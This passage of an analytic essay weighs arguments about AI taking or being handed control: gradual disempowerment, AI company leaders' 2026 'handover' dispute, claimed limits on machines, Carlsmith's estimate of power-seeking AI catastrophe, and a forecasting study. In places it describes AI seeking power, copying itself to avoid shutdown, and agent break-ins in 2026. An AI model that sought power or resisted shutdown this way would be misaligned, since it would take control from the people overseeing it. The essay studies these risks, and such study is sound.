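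In the economy, the loss could be hard to see. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American national output for over a century. Suppose that people's total income now grew by 2 percent a year while the economy grew by 10 percent. After 30 years people would be 81 percent richer, but their share of the economy would be

60% × (1.02^30 ÷ 1.10^30) ≈ 6%

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme version, machines outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, even if the economy looks rich on paper.

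### Could people still change course?

Voters could tax the machines' owners and share out the money, and shareholders could insist on keeping people in charge. Partly because they vote, pensioners already receive an income from an economy that no longer needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies with strict human oversight will lose business to those without it. That is a serious problem for one company acting alone. A government can reduce it by imposing the same rule on every company in the country, although it still has to worry about competitors abroad.

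Oil states offer a partial test of the argument, since oil revenue can fund a government whatever its citizens do. Several Gulf monarchies rely largely on oil revenue and give their citizens little say in government. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. It has remained one, and has saved much of the money for later generations. People who hold political power before machines replace their labour may therefore be able to keep it. But Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and no country has ever been able to do without both.

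The scenario also assumes that AI keeps advancing while people lose power, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in a critique of several such accounts. Those people may well interrupt the advance. Data centres need land and electricity, and 57 percent of Americans opposed having one built in their community in a 2026 survey cited by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

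Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in control, and in *AI as Normal Technology* they predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. Their prediction covers systems far more advanced than those of 2025, but not superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as usually described. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* fear that such jobs would turn people into thoughtless "approvers". Whether these researchers are right depends partly on how well people keep a skill when they mostly watch a machine perform it, a question the colonoscopy studies left open.

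Gradual disempowerment is also hard to refute, because it has no predicted date and no single event would mark its arrival. Its proponents ought to say what would count against it. The argument would look much weaker, for example, if labour's share of income stayed near 60 percent while AI took over a large part of today's work.

### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to argue publicly about whether people should deliberately hand over control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, lectured at Harvard on 22 October, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. In the published version, OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball says that many people in the industry quietly expect humans to lose their leading place in the world. He speaks for himself, not the company. His reasoning is close to that of Kulveit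 and colleagues. He argues that if human involvement only slows a business down, its owners have a strong incentive "to take their hands off the wheel".

A month later, on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees at Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once this is safe. Their reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, which holds that if the machine demonstrably saves more lives, insisting on a human driver is irrational and perhaps wrong. Mills also reported that Amodei had spoken in February of handing "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI, though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

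Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by the report that prompted his reply. In that reply, reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he separates governing society from carrying out tasks. He rejects government by AI for the same reason that he rejects autocracy, which he considers illegitimate even if it makes better decisions. He thinks automating tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug will save many lives, but he would limit automation where it eliminates too many jobs or lets AI build its own successors without meaningful supervision.

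Leaders of rival companies had already taken the opposite position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Amodei answered that some chief executives repeat slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. He has a point, since Meta and OpenAI both sell assistants that take over more of their users' work. But Anthropic itself stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September.

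All three men publicly oppose government by AI, and all three companies automate as many tasks as they can. Amodei's distinction is clear for a single task but much less clear for thousands together. A bank that lets AI decide who gets a mortgage has automated a task. If every bank does this and nobody can explain the decisions, machines largely determine who can buy a home, without anyone having voted for it. Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

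In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz thinks most of the companies know that a handover is a bad solution but have no better one. He considers every alternative worse except not building superintelligence. He believes the risk from AI is serious, and people who doubt that superintelligence is possible will see less urgency in his judgement.

### Machines or their owners?

Fjelland thinks AGI is impossible, while Kulveit and colleagues think AI may come to do nearly everything people do. Both expect that people could give up control without being forced to. Showing that machines have no will, or that belief in superintelligence resembles a religion, doesn't answer either argument, because a program can displace a worker or weaken a skill without wanting anything. Fjelland's worry applies even to present machines. Gradual disempowerment requires machines that can replace most human labour,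 which is close to the first of the five claims, but it doesn't require them to improve themselves rapidly or seek power.

It is less clear that either outcome counts as machine rule. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, an interview with the historian Jill Lepore, the journalist Chris Hedges says the greatest danger is the people who control AI, and names Altman and Musk. The Horizon case fits this view because people held the power throughout. The program was wrong, but Post Office managers chose to trust it and prosecute, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to overturn the convictions.

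Kulveit and colleagues think that power could also pass from the owners to the machines, because AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. One test is whether an owner can overrule the system and stay in business. If so, the owner is ruling through the machine. If the business fails because rivals didn't overrule their systems, the owner has little real choice, though people may still run the rivals and buy the products. If machines took over those roles too, "machine rule" would be a fair name for the result, even if no machine had sought it.

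Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse. Breaking up the AI companies would weaken their owners but increase the competition that pushes people out of decisions. Ball would restrict knowledge of advanced AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. The Harvard Salient objects that this could give a monopoly to a handful of companies, presumably including OpenAI.

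## How to weigh claims about what machines cannot do

What machines can do partly determines how much control people can safely give them and how much they could take without permission. Sceptics often say that a machine "cannot" do something, but they use the word for claims that need very different kinds of evidence.

### Five kinds of limit

| Kind of limit | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
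| Mathematical proof | No program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will stop | A proof, and a reason to think the theorem applies to the task in question |
| Law of physics | No signal travels faster than light | A well-tested law, and a calculation of how close the machine would have to come to it |
| One design | A single artificial neuron can't detect that exactly one of its two inputs is on | A proof or experiments about that design, which support nothing about other designs |
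| Today's systems | In 2025, AI agents failed at many ordinary office tasks | A fair test with a date on it, and a repeat on newer systems |
| Cost or speed of adoption | Factory owners needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity | Prices, accident records and the history of similar technologies |

Proofs and physical laws set permanent limits, but those limits seldom apply to the tasks people argue about. Human-level intelligence is physically possible, because a human brain achieves it with about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and 20 watts. Physics does limit speed. Light travels only 10 centimetres during one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, so the far ends of a data centre can't work in perfect step. A machine could reach that limit and still think much faster than any person.

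The other limits in the table can change, sometimes within months, so it is a mistake to present any of them as permanent. In 1969 the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical study of perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. The neuron in the table adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total passes a threshold. The threshold can't be below zero, or the neuron would fire with both inputs off. Each input alone must be enough to pass the threshold, so both together also pass it, and the neuron fires when it shouldn't.

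A second layer of neurons removes this problem. But Minsky and Papert added their "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to more layers would be sterile, and many readers took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Today's LLMs have dozens of layers. Landgrebe and Smith made a similar move when they argued from what existing mathematics can't model to what no mathematics could ever model. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they assume that any machine not proved impossible will be built soon.

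In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* group predicts that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make calculations about what it can't do "moot". Such systems might well find new designs, fix today's failures and lower many costs. They couldn't overturn a theorem or increase the speed of light, and they would still need chip factories, which take time to build. The prediction is more useful when its supporters say which obstacle AI would overcome, and how.

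### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple used a failure of current systems to make a claim about the limits of a whole approach. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles because their difficulty can be raised in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river, where no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

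Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers per model at each level of difficulty and used a simulator to check every move. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they were well within their length limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

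Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be running into "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning, but admitted that their puzzles represent only a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. They also tested only a handful of models, which had to write out every move in a single answer, so their results are weak support for calling the barriers fundamental.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) was a quick reply by Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, and "C. Opus", Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Lawsen credited Claude with most of the writing and, according to *Anthropic fires back* (Blackman, 2025), later described the exercise as a joke. But its objections are easy to check. They are that Apple mistook output limits and impossible puzzles for failures of reasoning.

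Some of the puzzles were indeed impossible, because Apple used a three-person boat in the larger river crossings, and nobody can get six or more pairs across with it. But the impossible puzzles don't explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

The objection about output is also partly right. The table assumes that each move takes ten tokens (word fragments) to write and that a model gets each move right 99.8 percent of the time. Both are round figures for illustration.

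| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

The models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so length explains a failure at 15 disks but not at 8, where they began to fail. Occasional mistakes explain more of the failures. A model that made one mistake in 500 moves would usually solve the puzzle with 5 disks and almost never with 12, without reasoning any worse. But occasional mistakes don't explain everything, because Claude went wrong within 50 moves with 12 disks, although it made more than 100 correct moves with 10.

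The models also had no tools, though they could write a program of about ten lines that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves for any number of disks. Banning tools is fair when testing whether an LLM can follow a long procedure in its own text, but the results are a poor guide to what an agent with a code editor can do.

Later systems went well past the point of collapse. In September 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps of a simple running calculation in one answer, without tools. Two months later, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used a small, cheap model, told it the method, asked for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. This was hardly independent reasoning, since people supplied the method and the voting scheme,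 but it shows that the collapse depended on how people used the models.

### A limit that nobody had proved

For a quarter of a century, computer scientists relied on a famous claim about what machines cannot do, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The problem can be pictured as n switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 17 is on". Each condition has three options, at least one of which must hold. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts, which is about a billion for 30 switches and a billion billion for 60.

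In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. Under this hypothesis, better methods might reduce the number of steps, but it would still grow exponentially. Researchers assumed the hypothesis without proof and used it to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard, by showing that a fast way to solve one of them would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

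On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that AI had refuted the hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) heard about OpenAI's result from students who came to his office. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new methods as

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent still grows almost as fast as n. But the factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed ε works for all n.

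In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo said in the same interview that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the result. A year earlier, Williams had helped rebut a journal article that claimed to prove a similar limit, that the general version of the problem, SAT, requires exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, argued that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible methods. The October results concern conditions of fixed length, so they don't settle that claim.

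Journalists had sometimes left out the word "hypothesis". In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk studied how to count the edits needed to turn one string of letters into another, which biologists do to compare DNA. They showed that nobody can greatly speed up the standard method unless a stronger version of the hypothesis is false, and they put this condition in their title. The Boston Globe's headline was "For 40 Years, Computer Scientists Looked for a Solution that Doesn't Exist." Indyk conceded in *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) that the headline left a lot to be desired. He also thought the stronger version was probably true, but the October results refuted it too. A much faster method may still not exist, because the same argument works from a related assumption that remains open.

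After the refutation, some coverage overstated the damage to earlier research. Brunner and colleagues quote a WIRED headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". According to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, Daniel Lokshtanov told WIRED that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results survive almost unchanged under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 instead. That hypothesis, which is also unproved, rules out exponents such as n^0.99, and the new methods don't get that low.

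Nobody can use the new methods in practice. Majdoddin (2026) improves Anthropic's method in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a paper written with Claude, but estimates that the improved version would beat the best older methods only on problems with more than 2^(8.6 billion) switches. No method in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could beat them on problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, and the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. AI has therefore refuted a limit in principle without changing the practical limit.

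### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Few of the claimed limits are certain, so some researchers estimate how likely machines are to get past all of them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have occurred.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
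| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that looks attractive but would seek power | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
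| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Modest changes to the inputs change the result greatly. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12 percent, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8 percent. Someone who raises only the first step, to 95 percent, because of this year's progress gets 7.5 percent. Someone who agrees with Pinker about motives might cut the third step to 4 percent and get 0.5 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

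Multiplying the probabilities of many stages can also bias the answer downwards. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at 2 percent. Trump's win alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so Silver should have put his chance at the sixth well above one half.

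Carlsmith discusses this objection. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and they hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never gives a step more than 80 percent will give a six-step argument at most 26 percent, and the same argument split into ten steps at most 11 percent. The catastrophe could also happen by a route that skips a step, so Carlsmith treats his figure as a lower bound. But merging the steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. His three-step version also gave about 5 percent, but this is a weak check because he had adjusted his numbers to agree with each other.

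### Small chances and Pascal's mugging

A 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone alive means about 400 million expected deaths. People take precautions against much less likely events. American regulators want serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. By this reasoning, campaigners for AI safeguards need to show only that the chance of a takeover is too large to ignore, not that a takeover is likely.

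Critics object that such reasoning could justify almost anything. They call it Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky himself coined in 2007. In a version by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal is almost certain this is a lie. But whatever nonzero probability p he gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward V so large that p × V exceeds the value of the wallet. If Pascal always follows expected value, he has to hand over the wallet.

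A Pascal's mugging works by promising a prize so large that it seems to outweigh a probability too small for anyone to have evidence about it. Carlsmith's estimate is not that small. Even a 0.12 percent chance of extinction would mean about 10 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify some precautions, if not a worldwide halt. A critic who thinks the true figure is one in a billion should argue for that figure, because calling the warning a mugging only assumes it.

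Some arguments for working on AI safety do come close to a mugging. In 2013 Bostrom reckoned that if humanity survives, at least 10^16 more people could live on Earth. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average,

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8

or 100 million lives. Nobody can tell whether a particular donation shifts the risk by that much, or even in which direction. The objection is strong here and much weaker against a rule that companies must let outsiders test their models. Precaution also has its own risks, since a long delay might cost the lives of people whom AI-designed medicines would have saved. Anyone who counts small chances of disaster has to count those losses as well.

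### Burden of proof and the choice of precedent

Each side tends to put the burden of proof on the other. Sceptics say that anyone who predicts an unprecedented catastrophe must prove it, and those who warn of the risk say that anyone who builds a potentially dangerous machine must prove it safe. Such rules help people decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, as when a court acquits a defendant who may be guilty, but they don't make the catastrophe more or less probable. To estimate its probability, forecasters often start from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and the choice of class can largely determine the estimate.

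The Forecasting Research Institute saw this happen in a 2023 project in which 22 people from the two sides worked together for eight weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the findings, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. All figures except the number of participants are medians.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
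|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 AI or risk specialists | 11 AI or risk specialists |
| Hours of work each | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work, by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
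| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group and the sceptics both thought very capable AI was about 90 percent likely this century, so different views of what machines can do don't explain the gap between their risk estimates. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, which rules out misunderstanding. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by the probability of very capable AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, about 23 percent for the concerned group and 0.13 percent for the sceptics. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond people in every relevant field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

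The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that humans often drove less intelligent species extinct when they arrived, including large mammals on most continents. Neither precedent fits AI well, because no earlier technology could make plans, and the species that died out didn't design humans as humans design AI.

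A reader who commented on the study thought sceptics have an easier job because they can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while the concerned side needs a long argument for why the future will differ. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people who have good forecasting records is a strong warning. That is a fair point, although skill at predicting events a year or two ahead may not extend to predictions about 2100. The concerned participants also came through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, so they don't represent AI experts in general.

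The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations would shift their views, such as a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The break-ins of summer 2026 came closer to such a demonstration, though people could still stop the agents once they noticed. It would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

### Definitions that move or stretch

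A claim about machine intelligence is hard to test if its meaning changes after each result. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Changing the definition is sometimes reasonable, as it was when people stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence after Deep Blue. But if sceptics never say in advance what would count as intelligence, no result can prove them wrong.

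Enthusiasts can stretch a definition of machine intelligence until it no longer measures ability. The Information reported in 2024 that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by whether OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profits. A company might earn that much from office software that nobody would call generally intelligent.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement of November 2025, uses a more demanding definition. It describes strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best people. At a workshop that July, some of the statement's authors had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

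Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the *AI 2027* side that AI might outscore human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. Both sides also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the *AI 2027* side had moved its forecasts much earlier and could hardly have agreed to that second point. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, because they think success on a benchmark is weak evidence that a machine can do the job.

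One of the joint predictions was that AI systems would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core of its 3-SAT method in October 2026 with no human input. If mathematics counts as science, the prediction has already failed. Its authors could reply that a theorem isn't an experiment, or that an independent scientist also chooses which problems are worth solving, but they hadn't specified either requirement.

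Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. The two sides nevertheless agreed that there should be outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They also agreed that nobody knows how to align even current AI reliably, and that such AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres on its own. They were still working together on measurements that would show early whose picture of the future was right.
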